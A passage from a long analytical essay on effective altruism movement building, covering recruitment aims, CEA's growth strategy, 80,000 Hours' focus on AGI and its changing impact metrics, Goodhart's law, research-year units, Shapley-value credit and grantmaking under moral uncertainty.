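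Cotton-Barratt measures everything in direct work, so a movement that grew tenfold would score the same whether it worked on the right problem or the wrong one. This matters for his own example, global poverty, which he chose in 2015 because it seemed the movement's standard cause. By 2017 he was more confident that it was not the most important one.

### Four things recruiters might want

Many movement builders want more labour and money for causes the movement has already chosen. A fellowship that trains AI safety researchers and a campaign for GiveWell's charities both serve this aim. Someone with this aim has little reason to fund a long seminar on whether AI is the right cause.

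Others want a community that can revise its choice of causes. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to movement builders, plans, for example, to focus on people willing to improve the world impartially, without assuming that AGI is near or that shrimp are sentient. People discussing the plan said that the community should be neither a factory nor a social club, and that judging it by lives saved or jobs filled would bias it towards one worldview.

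A third aim is for certain ideas to become widely accepted, whether or not people join the movement. A contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors on EA movement growth* wants every philanthropist to know what effective altruism is, and says almost none outside the movement do. Another supporter hopes the name "effective altruism" will eventually disappear because choosing charities by their results has become ordinary. They would count the Gates Foundation as a success even if nobody there had ever attended an effective altruism meeting.

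Finally, some organisers want to support existing members. A volunteer in London saw her job as helping people who had already pledged a tenth of their income stay in touch with each other. She felt this fitted badly with Giving What We Can's goal of a million pledgers. Giving What We Can replied that it values both aims, and that it had stopped supporting local groups mainly because it lacked the staff to run them safely.

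In Keeney's terms, the first three aims are means. Adding researchers is worthwhile if they work on a good cause, and being able to change causes is useful when the present choice might be wrong. Supporting members could also be a means if it keeps them giving for another twenty years. Someone who wants generous people to have friends for its own sake could treat that support as an end, but she should say so when applying for money meant for malaria or AI.

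### A fellowship and a seminar

Suppose a funder has $200,000 and two proposals, each for 40 people. The first is a fellowship that would train participants in AI safety, and ten of them would enter the field who otherwise would not have. The second is a seminar where participants would compare causes from scratch and hear well-prepared speakers argue against the movement's current ranking. Four participants would enter AI safety who otherwise would not have.

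The seminar would also make the movement more likely to notice a mistake. Using invented figures, assume that if a cause three times as good as AI safety exists, the seminar raises the movement's chance of finding it by 2 percentage points, and that 500 people would then switch to it. Each switch would gain as much as two extra AI safety careers, so the expected gain is 0.02 × 500 × 2, or 20 AI safety careers, times the probability that such a cause exists.

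| | Fellowship | Seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Additional people in AI safety | 10 | 4 |
| Added chance of finding a better cause, if one exists | 0 | 2 points |
| Total in AI safety careers, if a better cause has a 10% chance of existing | 10 | 6 |
| Total, if the chance is 30% | 10 | 10 |
| Total, if the chance is 50% | 10 | 14 |

A funder who wants more labour for AI safety should choose the fellowship, while one who wants the movement to be able to change its mind should choose the seminar. If she wants both because of the good they eventually do, her choice depends on how likely she thinks it is that the movement has missed something much better. She would struggle to estimate the 2 points, though. She can count researchers, but she could fund the seminar for ten years without learning whether it had helped the movement notice mistakes sooner.

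### CEA's case for growth

CEA calls its approach "principles-first". Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, said in 2024 that effective altruism is bigger than any one cause and that its value lies in asking how best to help others and in offering tools to answer that question. This sounds like a commitment to a community that can revise its choices. One reader told CEA that principles such as "recognition of tradeoffs" were too vague to act on.

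The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) focuses its strategy for 2025 and 2026 on growth. It expects that more people applying the movement's principles would do more good through their careers and donations, and that growth would show funders and possible recruits that the movement has recovered from the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. CEA says it will not pursue growth regardless of the risks, which include damage to the community's culture and reasoning. It also says it exists to serve the world, not the community, so it treats support for members as a means to that end.

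CEA set a growth target of 10 to 15 per cent for 2026, below the growth it achieved in 2025, because it wants time to prepare for much faster growth from 2027. Its spending rose by only 0.4 per cent in 2025 on a like-for-like basis, so that year's growth doesn't seem to have come from a bigger budget. It also held off advertising a jobs board it thought wasn't ready.

The growth was uneven. CEA reports that attendance at its introductory summits rose from 409 to 1,095, and attendance at introductory events at a set of pilot universities rose from 205 to 638. Over the same year, the number of people who read at least 20 posts and wrote at least one post or comment on the EA Forum, the movement's main place for public argument, fell slightly from 1,809 to 1,798. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, the departing head of the Forum team recalls wanting a steadier supply of good writing from a small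 group of strong contributors. This didn't fit CEA's goals at the time, so it concentrated on growth and cut the capacity it spent on the Forum. The steady number of contributors doesn't show whether the quality of argument changed, but growth and good writing were competing for the same staff.

### The dispute over growth and open inquiry

*My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* (Besceli, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of this strategy. Besceli used to carry out a version of it himself, and he draws on his years managing CEA's community-building grants and his later work at the EA Infrastructure Fund. He argues that a recruitment funnel is hard to combine with open inquiry because its designers already know where they want recruits to end up.

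He describes two ways this happens. When he managed the grants, he judged groups largely by members who had found promising jobs, so organisers had a reason to steer people towards careers he would recognise. Recruiters also find it easier to attract people who already agree with the movement's conclusions. Those who share its principles but doubt its conclusions seem less committed, get fewer opportunities and drift away. If he is right, the fellowship in the example might make the movement slightly worse at noticing mistakes. If it lowered the chance of finding a better cause by one percentage point, the seminar would be the better choice once that cause had a 20 per cent chance of existing, instead of 30.

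Besceli goes further and says that effective altruism is dying, both as a community and as an intellectual project. He knows of no long-standing members who belong to a local group, and many now call themselves "EA-adjacent". He also thinks CEA treats the FTX scandal as damage to the movement's image. In his view, the real problem was trust, since prominent people in the movement had celebrated Bankman-Fried, and better publicity would not make the movement more trustworthy.

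Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, replied that the movement's questions matter but that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". She accepted that no metric is perfect, but said that limiting growth has downsides too and asked for evidence of where CEA was harming the community. Another reader, Tristan Katz, compared community builders to science teachers, who explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet while encouraging students to question things. When asked whether the movement's conclusions were as secure as cell biology, Katz compared them instead to economics or conservation biology. A critic answered that economists vigorously dispute the movement's arguments about AI.

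The evidence that the movement is dying is weak. Besceli relies on his acquaintances and on a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70 per cent of respondents called effective altruism an ideology. In the movement's own 2024 survey, overall satisfaction was stable, although older members were less satisfied than newer ones. That survey came too early to show any effect of the growth strategy. Another organiser suggested that experienced members stay away from local groups simply because they already see each other at work and among friends.

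His point about incentives is stronger, because it would hold even if everyone were happy. An organiser who needs members to take certain jobs cannot easily give them neutral advice. McCurdy is right that somebody has to act on the answers, but her reply mostly defends putting more labour into the movement's causes, while CEA's principles describe a community that might change those causes. CEA could pursue both aims, and probably should, but it would then have to say how many additional recruits it would give up to make the community better at finding its own mistakes.

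### 80,000 Hours chooses a cause

In 2025, 80,000 Hours made the opposite choice from CEA and announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought that AGI by 2030 was plausible, that people still had a chance to influence it before governments settled on laws, and that it had too few staff to cover AI properly alongside everything else. It would keep its older articles online but do little or no research into careers outside AI. It described the change as a bet that might fail.

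A reader objected that the movement was losing its best entry point for people interested in different causes. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building trust and a high search ranking, which smaller organisations could not quickly replace, so she would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. A staff member replied that they had considered a separate website, but that the existing one didn't convey how urgent they believed AI was. Work on pandemics and nuclear weapons would still count where it helped with a world changed by AI. The staff member also conceded that 80,000 Hours might lose some of its traditional audience, which could even reduce its impact on AI.

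Short timelines do strengthen the case for recruiting directly. Suppose AGI arrives at the start of 2030 and a recruit needs two years of training. Someone who joins at the start of 2027 has one year to work on the problem. If she instead spends 2027 recruiting someone else, that person finishes training just as AGI arrives. Short timelines also make the seminar less valuable, because people who changed causes would have little time to use what they had learned. If AGI arrives in 2045, both her recruiting and the seminar have many years to produce results.

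80,000 Hours still describes its ultimate aim as doing the most good for others, whatever the cause. It no longer spends much effort on whether focusing on AI is the best way to do that, which is reasonable for one organisation that has studied the question for years. If every organisation stopped examining the question, the movement would depend on AI being the right focus.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) proposes that the movement take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including neglected problems such as the welfare of AI systems, the use of AI for persuasion, the concentration of power and the governance of space. He wants to take AI seriously while leaving open the question of what the movement should achieve. Some people instead think the movement will fade as AI safety becomes a field of its own, and others want it to return to global health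 and animals. MacAskill also wants the movement to put honest discussion ahead of public relations.

These problems have no settled answers, so they suit people who are used to asking unfamiliar questions. Recruiting for them would mean looking for people who can revise their views, which brings the two aims closer together. But MacAskill's list depends on AGI being the most important event of the coming decades. A student who doubts that, or who thinks malaria nets are a better use of her money, would need a community that was also open to causes other than AI.

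### Recruiting for AI safety as effective altruism

A funder who only wants more AI safety researchers has to decide whether to advertise a course on AI safety or one on effective altruism. People can worry about AI without accepting any of the movement's moral philosophy, as Nanda argued. Some also avoid the effective altruism name. One candidate for a job at CEA said she had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put effective altruism on her CV.

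Suppose that, of 100 engineering students, 20 would take an AI safety course and 10 of those would enter the field, while 10 would take an effective altruism course and three would enter it. The effective altruism course is better only if its recruits do, on average, more than three times as much good as the AI safety course's recruits. That is possible, and 80,000 Hours thinks that effective altruism's habits of thought matter most in jobs where people could do a lot of harm by accident, such as those at AI companies. But an AI safety course could teach many of those habits too, so a funder should ask for some evidence that the recruits would differ this much before choosing the course that produces fewer of them.

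Funders who want the same researchers may still disagree about where those researchers should work. One reader of Besceli's post thought it very plausible that effective altruism would end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, and considered this mostly bad. Another replied that Anthropic jobs were a tiny share of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommends.

The name "effective altruism" fits better when a funder wants a community that can change its mind, but only if the question of which cause to prioritise is really open. In 2024 Robinson acknowledged that most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned mainly with risks from new technology, and that its funders' views were one reason AI safety received more attention than other causes. Besceli thinks that people who want recruits for AI safety should say so. An organiser can be honest about her own view and still teach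 an open course. The course is about effective altruism if she and her funder would count it as a success when a student works through all the arguments and decides to spend her career on farmed fish. If they would count that as a loss, they are running an AI safety course and should advertise it as one.

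## How measures of movement building diverge from its aims

Even a funder who knows exactly what she wants from a recruitment programme can't observe a student's next thirty years of work before deciding whether to renew the grant. She has to rely on a proxy, such as the number of students who change their career plans. 80,000 Hours has published reviews of its own impact for more than a decade and has replaced its main measure several times after finding problems with it.

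### Counting changed plans

80,000 Hours first counted a "significant plan change" when someone's confidence in pursuing a career path, cause or next step shifted by at least 20 per cent, the person credited 80,000 Hours, and there was a plausible story about how it had caused the shift. *New definition of a significant plan change* says the organisation dropped this definition because a 20 per cent shift is hard to measure, and because someone who went from 80 to 100 per cent sure of an existing plan technically qualified, though it never counted such people.

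For its 2015 evaluation, 80,000 Hours used a new definition, under which it records a plan change when someone says it caused them to change their intended career path in a way they think increases their lifetime impact. A student who switches from maths to economics counts, and so does someone who starts giving away an extra 10 per cent of her income. Someone who changes her mind about which cause is most pressing, without changing her work or donations, doesn't count. This rule makes sense if the aim is labour and money, but if the aim is a community that can revise its choice of causes, the rule leaves out much of what a good seminar would achieve.

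The staff knew that a count of changes was not the same as impact. They related the two like this:

> impact = number of significant plan changes × value of the average change

They tracked the number every month but estimated the average value only once every year or two, which kept the hard judgements out of the monthly figure. But a team can raise the number by reaching people who make smaller changes, and the average may fall for a long time before anyone checks it.

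### Giving the changes different weights

In October 2015, 80,000 Hours began scoring each plan change 0.1, 1 or 10 according to how much extra good it expected the change to do. Someone who moved to an organisation like GiveWell, or became a donor of over $100,000 a year, typically scored 10. Someone who took the Giving What We Can pledge typically scored 1, and someone who moved to a job with better training but no clear connection to a pressing problem scored 0.1. The sum of these scores is the number of impact-adjusted significant plan changes.

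80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* reports 453 changes by the end of 2015 and an adjusted total of 606.6, although the yearly figures add up to 600.6. The last row below divides the adjusted figure by the raw one.

| | To end of 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan changes | 26 | 74 | 353 | 453 |
| Impact-adjusted plan changes | 125 | 148.7 | 326.9 | 600.6 |
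| Average score | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

In 2015 the raw count grew by 377 per cent and the adjusted count by 120 per cent. The organisation was achieving more by its own estimate, but the raw count alone would have made the improvement look about three times as large. Visits to the website had more than tripled that year, and people who read an article probably make smaller changes on average than people who get personal advice.

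The first column is less reliable. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reported 107 changes by December 2013, not 26. The staff later withdrew some cases and moved others to the year when the person made a more valuable change, but they described the revisions since their previous report as slight. If 107 is more accurate, the average score for that period would be about 1.2, so only the fall between 2014 and 2015 is clear.

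Success at one aim can also substitute for success at another in these scores. 80,000 Hours (2016) estimated that it had caused 115 people to take the Giving What We Can pledge that year. Giving What We Can valued their donations at about £5 million, or £43,000 per person. 80,000 Hours thought this alone plausibly justified its costs, "although our aim is to solve talent gaps rather than funding gaps".

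80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* recounts that in 2017 the staff set out to triple the adjusted total while also concentrating on changes that scored 10. These aims conflicted because the projects the staff had planned were better suited to producing changes that scored 1, and the larger changes took one to three years to appear. Ten pledges earned as many points as one move to a top organisation, but the pledges would arrive in time for the next review. The staff dropped the target halfway through the year.

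80,000 Hours then extended the scale to 100 and 1,000, which let a few people dominate the total. By the end of 2018 it had recorded about 6,000 points in total, roughly a sixth of them from one person rated 1,000 in 2017. The 2018 total missed its target of 2,200 by 487 and was lower than the 2017 total. Without the person rated 1,000, it would have been 31 per cent higher than in 2017, so whether the total rose or fell depended on how staff had rated one career.

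### What the people themselves said

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, found a more serious problem when she followed up with some of the people behind the most valuable changes in the 2018 review. She asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some described a much smaller role for it than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours had claimed twice as much impact on the changes it tracked as it actually had. Five changes rated 100 or more no longer met the standard after the staff reviewed them.

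An error of that size could matter a great deal to a funder. 80,000 Hours had judged that a typical change rated 100 was worth at least a year of work by someone as effective as its own staff, and producing 100 points had taken 0.45 years of staff time. The benefit was therefore more than double the staff time spent. If we halve the benefit, it falls to 0.5 years, which removes most of the reported margin even before we count the money spent. This doesn't show that 80,000 Hours was a poor investment, since it said "a year or more" and knew it was missing some of its successes.

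The staff found other mistakes. When they credited themselves with speeding up a career move, they hadn't properly subtracted the skills the person would have gained by moving later. They had rated similar cases inconsistently. They had also put a lot of effort into a points system that many donors didn't find useful and that often didn't help the organisation set its own priorities.

Harm was especially easy to miss. In 2018 the staff began recording changes that had made someone's career worse. They listed four, each with a score of −1, but thought they had probably missed many. People who leave in disappointment have little reason to fill in a survey. Harm can also take years to appear. In one advising call before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biological research, and the advisee published work and later regretted it because it might contribute to dangerous technology.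 80,000 Hours also now deeply regrets having presented Sam Bankman-Fried as a positive example of earning money to give away.

### Peak years and a checklist

In 2019, 80,000 Hours spent about one person-year on two replacements. The first was a set of detailed case studies of the most valuable changes, which produced an estimate in discounted, impact-adjusted peak years. Each unit is roughly a year of work at the height of someone's career, adjusted for how much good the work does and discounted if it lies in the future. Measuring in years can distinguish a permanent change of direction from one that would have happened later anyway. Michael Page, a former lawyer who went on to work in AI policy, estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought his move forward by two years. On this measure, 80,000 Hours should get credit for about two years of his work rather than his whole career.

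The person who ran the organisation's impact evaluation called this the closest they had come to a satisfactory single number, but thought it had major problems. The results arrived years late and took hundreds of hours to produce. Different staff members gave the same case different ratings, and so did the same person on different occasions. Interviewees were mostly answering questions from the organisation that had helped them, so they might exaggerate out of politeness. The cases were confidential, so outsiders couldn't check them. The case studies also covered only a small fraction of the organisation's effects.

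The second replacement was the criteria-based plan change. To meet the criteria, someone had to have taken a different job or graduate course, with at least a 30 per cent chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. This measure was meant to be quicker and more consistent, with fewer judgements about how valuable each career was. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the criteria.

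If each of those 266 people had exactly a 30 per cent chance of doing something else without 80,000 Hours, then it caused about 80 of the changes. If all of them would certainly have done something else, it caused all 266. We can't tell from the count alone where in that range the true number lies, or whether the new jobs were better than the old ones. When the staff read the answers, they considered 19 cases the most impressive and another 69 moderately impressive, leaving about two-thirds in neither group. They also weren't sure how well the criteria identified the few changes that mattered most.

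The former head of evaluation at 80,000 Hours said the organisation had never found one final number strong enough to rely on as a company relies on revenue, though it was natural to want one. Instead, it weighed its own and others' surveys, its case studies, data on how people used its services, and opinions about the quality of its visible work. This mix is harder to chart and gives staff more room to favour whichever source makes them look best, so a funder might reasonably ask them to say in advance what result would change their plans.

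### What 80,000 Hours reports now

80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* are now short updates every six months. The last longer review (80,000 Hours, 2025) gives three figures for the whole organisation: its staff, its costs and the hours people spend with its articles, podcasts and videos. 80,000 Hours warns in a note that these "lead metrics" are not the only things it cares about. Engagement comes early in a possible career change, so the organisation can count it quickly.

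Between 2022 and 2024, engagement rose by 30 per cent, from 445,955 hours to 578,733, while spending rose by 56 per cent, from $6.66 million to $10.38 million. Spending per hour of engagement therefore rose from about $15 to about $18. But the spending also paid for advice and a job board, which the hours exclude, so this increase doesn't show that the organisation became less efficient.

Over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and sponsorship of YouTube channels, and the results generally met or exceeded its expectations. Its newsletter subscribers doubled to about 560,000 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Then an analysis in 2025 suggested that the adverts weren't attracting enough of the most promising people for the money. 80,000 Hours cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to about $1 million.

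Subscriber numbers can still matter, and dismissing a measure without checking it is as much of a mistake as trusting it unchecked. In April 2019 the staff removed the newsletter sign-up from the home page because they thought it attracted people who weren't very interested. About eight months later they found that people who had signed up that way opened the emails about as often as other subscribers. Removing it had cut new subscriptions by about 40 per cent throughout that time.

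The job figures come closer to measuring what the organisation wants. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, covering the second half of 2025, says staff surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 new placements through the job board. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, the board supplied about 21 per cent of the top candidates. It also sent more weak candidates than the year before. A count of clicks or applications would have recorded those extra candidates as progress, even though they gave employers more applications to read.

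Its service that finds candidates for employers had a similar problem. Automation cut the human work in each search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes, and staff completed 100 searches in one quarter, about double their previous record. By the end of the year they were putting more effort into human-led searches, because they thought a few excellent searches for the best organisations were worth more than many good ones.

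### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy. Goodhart's law is the more general idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which require different remedies.

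In the regressional kind, a measure combines what we care about with luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a funder ranks many student groups by how many members changed career last year, and half of the variation between groups is due to chance. If the top group had 12 more career changes than average, she should expect about 6 more than average from it next year, even if no group cheated or responded to the ranking. She can correct for this by using several years of results and by expecting the best group to do worse next time.

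The extremal kind occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails at extreme ones. People who listen to more hours of a long podcast might be more likely to change career, but a video with five million views may not produce a proportional number of researchers. By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours had recorded more than twice as many engagement hours as in all of 2024, mainly because of its videos, and it suspected that its podcast audience was less engaged on YouTube than elsewhere. A funder should therefore check whether the relationship still holds after a large jump in the measure.

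Causal divergence occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, even though the two were previously correlated. 80,000 Hours found that people who changed their plans were much more likely to complete its impact survey if they subscribed to the newsletter. Signing up more of these people could therefore increase the number of recorded plan changes without causing any new ones. Comparing survey response rates before and after a marketing campaign would help detect this.

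The adversarial kind involves other people with aims of their own. If students learn that a generous fellowship favours applicants who say they care about AI safety, some will say so for the money. Applicants' stated interest then partly reflects whether they know what the fellowship favours. More data of the same kind won't help much, because applicants can adapt to that too. The funder may need to check what fellows do two years later, or offer less money to people whose interest she can't verify.

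### When organisers' funding depends on members' jobs

The Centre for Effective Altruism's community building grants come closest to the adversarial kind, although the organisers involved may have been entirely sincere. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, Besceli recalls that when he managed these grants from 2018 to 2021, a group's further funding depended largely on its members' new jobs. Many organisers also gave members individual career advice.

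A student might be choosing between a job at a well-known AI policy institute and a doctorate in economics. Her group's organiser thinks the doctorate probably suits her better. If she takes the job, the group gains a case study that the grantmaker will easily recognise. If she starts the doctorate, the group may have nothing to show for several years. An organiser whose salary depends on the grant has a reason to mention the job first and dwell on its advantages, perhaps without noticing. Besceli says he would be wary of a university careers counsellor who was paid on those terms.

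He now thinks judging groups this way was a mistake, but says it is "difficult to tell exactly what effect this had". His account shows that the incentive existed, but not how often organisers acted on it. Finding that out would require comparing the advice from organisers whose funding depended on members' jobs with the advice from organisers whose funding didn't. Besceli suspects, but doesn't know, that judging community building by members' careers is still fairly common. He thinks counting attendance or engagement distorts behaviour less, but it can still reward an organiser for drawing in someone whose time would be better spent elsewhere.

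Some of the evidence went beyond job titles. CEA surveyed 145 members of groups supported by ten major grants from 2019 and judged that 86 of them, or 59 per cent, had taken significant action based on a good understanding of the movement's ideas. Asking about understanding improves on counting job titles, because a student who has merely followed her organiser's advice should do badly. But CEA still had to decide what counted as significant action, and a member who thought carefully and left the movement might not have qualified. CEA also reported that one group, at Brown University, went from no "highly engaged" members to 37 within a year, by the organiser's own assessment.

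To find out whether a group gives its members honest career advice, a funder could ask someone outside the group to interview a random sample of members, including those who left, about whether they had heard good arguments against the careers the group favoured. She would learn less from this about how many researchers the group had produced, so if she wants both researchers and honest advice, she has to look for evidence of both.

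### Mistaking the measure for the strategy

An organiser can also neglect the aim without any conflict of interest. Psychologists and accounting researchers use the term surrogation for cases where a manager who uses a measure of a strategy comes to treat it as the strategy itself. For example, a company that wants loyal customers might track satisfaction scores, and its managers might then try to raise the scores even when this doesn't make customers more loyal.

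Jongwoon Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation, in which people confuse a strategy with its measure, in experiments where participants acted as managers. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), participants paid on several measures of the same strategic goal were less prone to surrogation than those paid on only one. With several measures, it is harder to forget that each captures only part of the goal. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) found that people who helped choose the strategy were also less likely to confuse it with its measure.

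These experiments used invented businesses and short tasks, whereas a movement builder may report the same figure to the same funder for five years. The longer period could make the confusion worse or give her time to notice it. The results offer some support for 80,000 Hours' decision to weigh several kinds of evidence, but the measures need to have different faults. Website visits, newsletter subscribers and hours of video all measure attention, so tracking all three instead of two does little to help people remember that the aim is to solve problems.

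A funder could easily let organisers help choose the strategy by asking them to write down what their group is for before telling them what she will count, much as Keeney asks people to state their objectives before looking at options. An organiser who has written "help members reach their own well-reasoned conclusions" is more likely to object when the only question on the renewal form is how many members now work in AI safety.

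In 2019, 80,000 Hours concluded that it had concentrated on filling skill shortages and changing people's career plans, and had paid too little attention to its effects on the culture of effective altruism. It thought those effects could plausibly matter more in the long run, though they were hard to measure.

### A year of research as the unit

Instead of counting people, a funder of AI safety could try to measure the research they will do. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models of its programmes for students and professionals that used the quality-adjusted research year. One such year is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning field, at peak productivity, doing the work now on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model. The Center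 adjusts other people's work up or down from there. In simplified form:

> quality-adjusted research years = years of work × ability × relevance × productivity × chance of staying in the field × discount for later work

The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it. Suppose a fellowship persuades a scientist of average ability to spend five years on a topic three times as relevant as adversarial robustness. She has, on average, a 60 per cent chance of still being in the field, and we discount her work by a fifth because some of it comes later. That gives 5 × 3 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 7.2. Without the fellowship she would have spent the same years on adversarial robustness itself, worth 2.4, so the fellowship adds 4.8. (These figures are invented.)

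The Center's tentative results suggested that its programmes for professionals, which included a competition and events at a major machine-learning conference, compared favourably with paying a scientist or a doctoral student to do research. That is plausible, because an event can slightly change the topics that many established researchers work on. But adding up small changes across many people also makes the result sensitive to small errors. An organiser who believes that a workshop moved each of 200 researchers 2 per cent of the way towards a safety topic would credit it with the equivalent of four researchers, but could not easily distinguish 2 per cent from zero by asking people who enjoyed the workshop.

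The unit is much better than a head count in that it subtracts what would have happened anyway and distinguishes a brief interest from a career. But most of the disagreement about what to fund is now about how to set the relevance factor. If a second assessor thinks the scientist's new topic is six times as relevant as adversarial robustness, the fellowship adds 12 research years instead of 4.8. A third assessor might think the topic mainly helps companies build more capable systems, and give it a negative weight. The three assessors could agree on every fact about the fellowship and still disagree about whether to renew it.

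Counting research years misses some valuable work. A participant who becomes an official and writes a sensible law adds no research years, and neither does one who runs the office that ten researchers need to do their work. The unit also measures only labour, not whether anybody uses the results. As with Lena's fifty researchers, the total would be the same if a company ignored the findings.

### Dividing the credit for one recruit

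With all these measures, it is also hard to assign credit when several organisations help the same person. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Cassidy, a doctor who found its article on medicine while searching online for ways to have more impact. She moved into public health, attended local effective altruism events, and then got advice from 80,000 Hours, whose staff introduced her to a research institute in Oxford. She then worked there on biological risks, and Open Philanthropy funded her doctorate. 80,000 Hours says it is only partly responsible for such changes, even when they would not have happened without it.

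To simplify, suppose that a recruit would have stayed in medicine if she hadn't met an adviser, whom she would never have met without a local group. Her new work will be worth 10 units. Removing either the group or the adviser would lose all of that value, so each has a counterfactual impact of 10. If both report this figure, a funder who adds up their reports will count 20 units of benefit instead of 10.

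Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divide a total among its contributors so that the shares always add up to it. To calculate them, we imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, measure how much each adds on arrival, and average that amount over every possible order. Whichever of the group and the adviser arrives first adds 0 and the other adds 10, so each averages 5.

The two methods also differ in the opposite case, where either organisation would have been enough on its own.

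| | Both are necessary | Either would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact of each | 10 | 0 |
| Sum of the two counterfactual figures | 20 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of the two Shapley values | 10 | 10 |

An organisation deciding whether to continue should use its counterfactual impact, given what the others will do. If the adviser is certain to carry on and the group costs 6 units to run, the group is worth running, because closing it would lose all 10 units of value. Judging it by its Shapley value of 5 would wrongly favour closing it. If either organisation alone would have been enough, the group could close without any loss, though its Shapley value would still be 5.

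Shapley values suit a different task, dividing credit for work already done. A funder can add them across a movement's annual reports without counting the same recruit twice. Giving What We Can uses a simpler rule for the same purpose. Its guidance for 2025 assigns $10,000 per pledge to the organisation that caused it and $5,000 to Giving What We Can for keeping in touch with the pledger afterwards. Fixed shares are easy to apply, but they can't reflect how much each organisation contributed in a particular case.

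A funder deciding whether to pay for both organisations should compare their total cost with the whole gain and fund both or neither, because neither counterfactual impact nor Shapley values are reliable for this decision. Suppose each organisation costs 6. If two funders rely on counterfactual impact, and each assumes that the other organisation will continue, each will pay 6 for a gain of 10, and together they will spend 12 to get 10. Using Shapley values would have prevented this, since each organisation's share of the gain is 5, which is less than its cost. But if the group costs 7 and the adviser costs 1, a funder using Shapley values would reject the group, even though the pair would produce 10 units for 8.

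## How to choose when the objective is uncertain or disputed

Most of the funders discussed so far knew what they wanted but had trouble measuring it. A funder may also be unsure whether to adopt Ruth's person-affecting objective or Omar's total view, or sit on a board where each has supporters, and still have to spend the money this year. Philosophers and foundations have proposed several procedures for turning divided opinions into a decision, and these often lead to different grants.

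### One budget and four procedures

Suppose the director of a foundation has $10 million and takes three moral views seriously. Her credence in a view is how likely she thinks it is to be right. She can fund project X, Y or W. The table shows how much good each project would do with the full $10 million, according to each view. The scores are invented, and for now we assume a point is worth the same on all three views.

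| | View A (credence 50%) | View B (30%) | View C (20%) | Expected score | Expected score if C's points count 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 100 | 23 | 20,003 |
| W | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 11,044 |

The simplest procedure is to act on the view she finds most credible, which Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* calls My Favorite Theory. She finds view A most credible, so she funds X, although she thinks there is an even chance that X will do no good. Her choice also depends on how she divides up the views. If she splits A into two versions that differ only on a point irrelevant to these projects, and gives each 25 per cent credence, then B becomes the most credible view and she has to fund W.

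She could instead maximise expected value by multiplying each score by her credence in that view and adding the results. W then comes first with 55, against 50 for X and 23 for Y. But if view C counts all future generations, she might think that far more is at stake if C is true. If C's points are worth 1,000 times as much as the others, Y comes first by a wide margin, and a multiplier of five would be enough to put it first. If A's points were instead worth a quarter more than the others, X would come first.

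A third procedure is to divide the budget in proportion to her credences and spend each view's share on the project that is best according to that view. She then puts $5 million into X for view A, $3 million into W for view B and $2 million into Y for view C. The fourth is to imagine representatives of each view voting or bargaining over the whole budget.

The director can therefore justify any of the three projects, or a mixture, without changing her mind about morality or what the projects would achieve. To make "Do the most good, allowing for moral uncertainty" a complete objective, she has to say which procedure she is using and, if she adds up scores, how she compares a point under one moral view with a point under another.

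### Is there a common scale?

In 2018 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave an example of how hard that comparison is. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a chicken matters 1 per cent as much as a person, and a 50 per cent chance that it doesn't matter at all. If she measures everything in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5 per cent of a person on average, so improving the lives of 300,000 chickens is better than doing the same for 1,000 people. If she measures everything in chicken lives, a person is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. If we take that number to be a million, a person is worth about 500,000 chickens on average, and helping the 1,000 people is better by a factor of more than a thousand.

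Open Philanthropy found the first method more intuitive, because someone who counts animals does seem to see more value at stake in the world, but it knew of no clear principle for choosing between the two. It also had a more practical worry about how to treat the view of people who ignore chickens, or the distant future, because they distrust calculations built on guesses. A donor who guesses the probability that this distrust is justified and puts it into an expected-value calculation has already rejected their view, by relying on the kind of calculation they distrust.

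Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* concludes that there is often no shared scale, though it calls this a controversial position. It also accepts that a funder who doesn't use a common scale will fail to maximise impact by any single standard. If the director could move $1 million from one view's projects to another's and chooses not to, she is acting as if the two uses were about equally good, even if she would not say so.

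### Dividing the money among worldviews

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) is the best-known defence of dividing a budget. Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can concern facts and methods as well as values.

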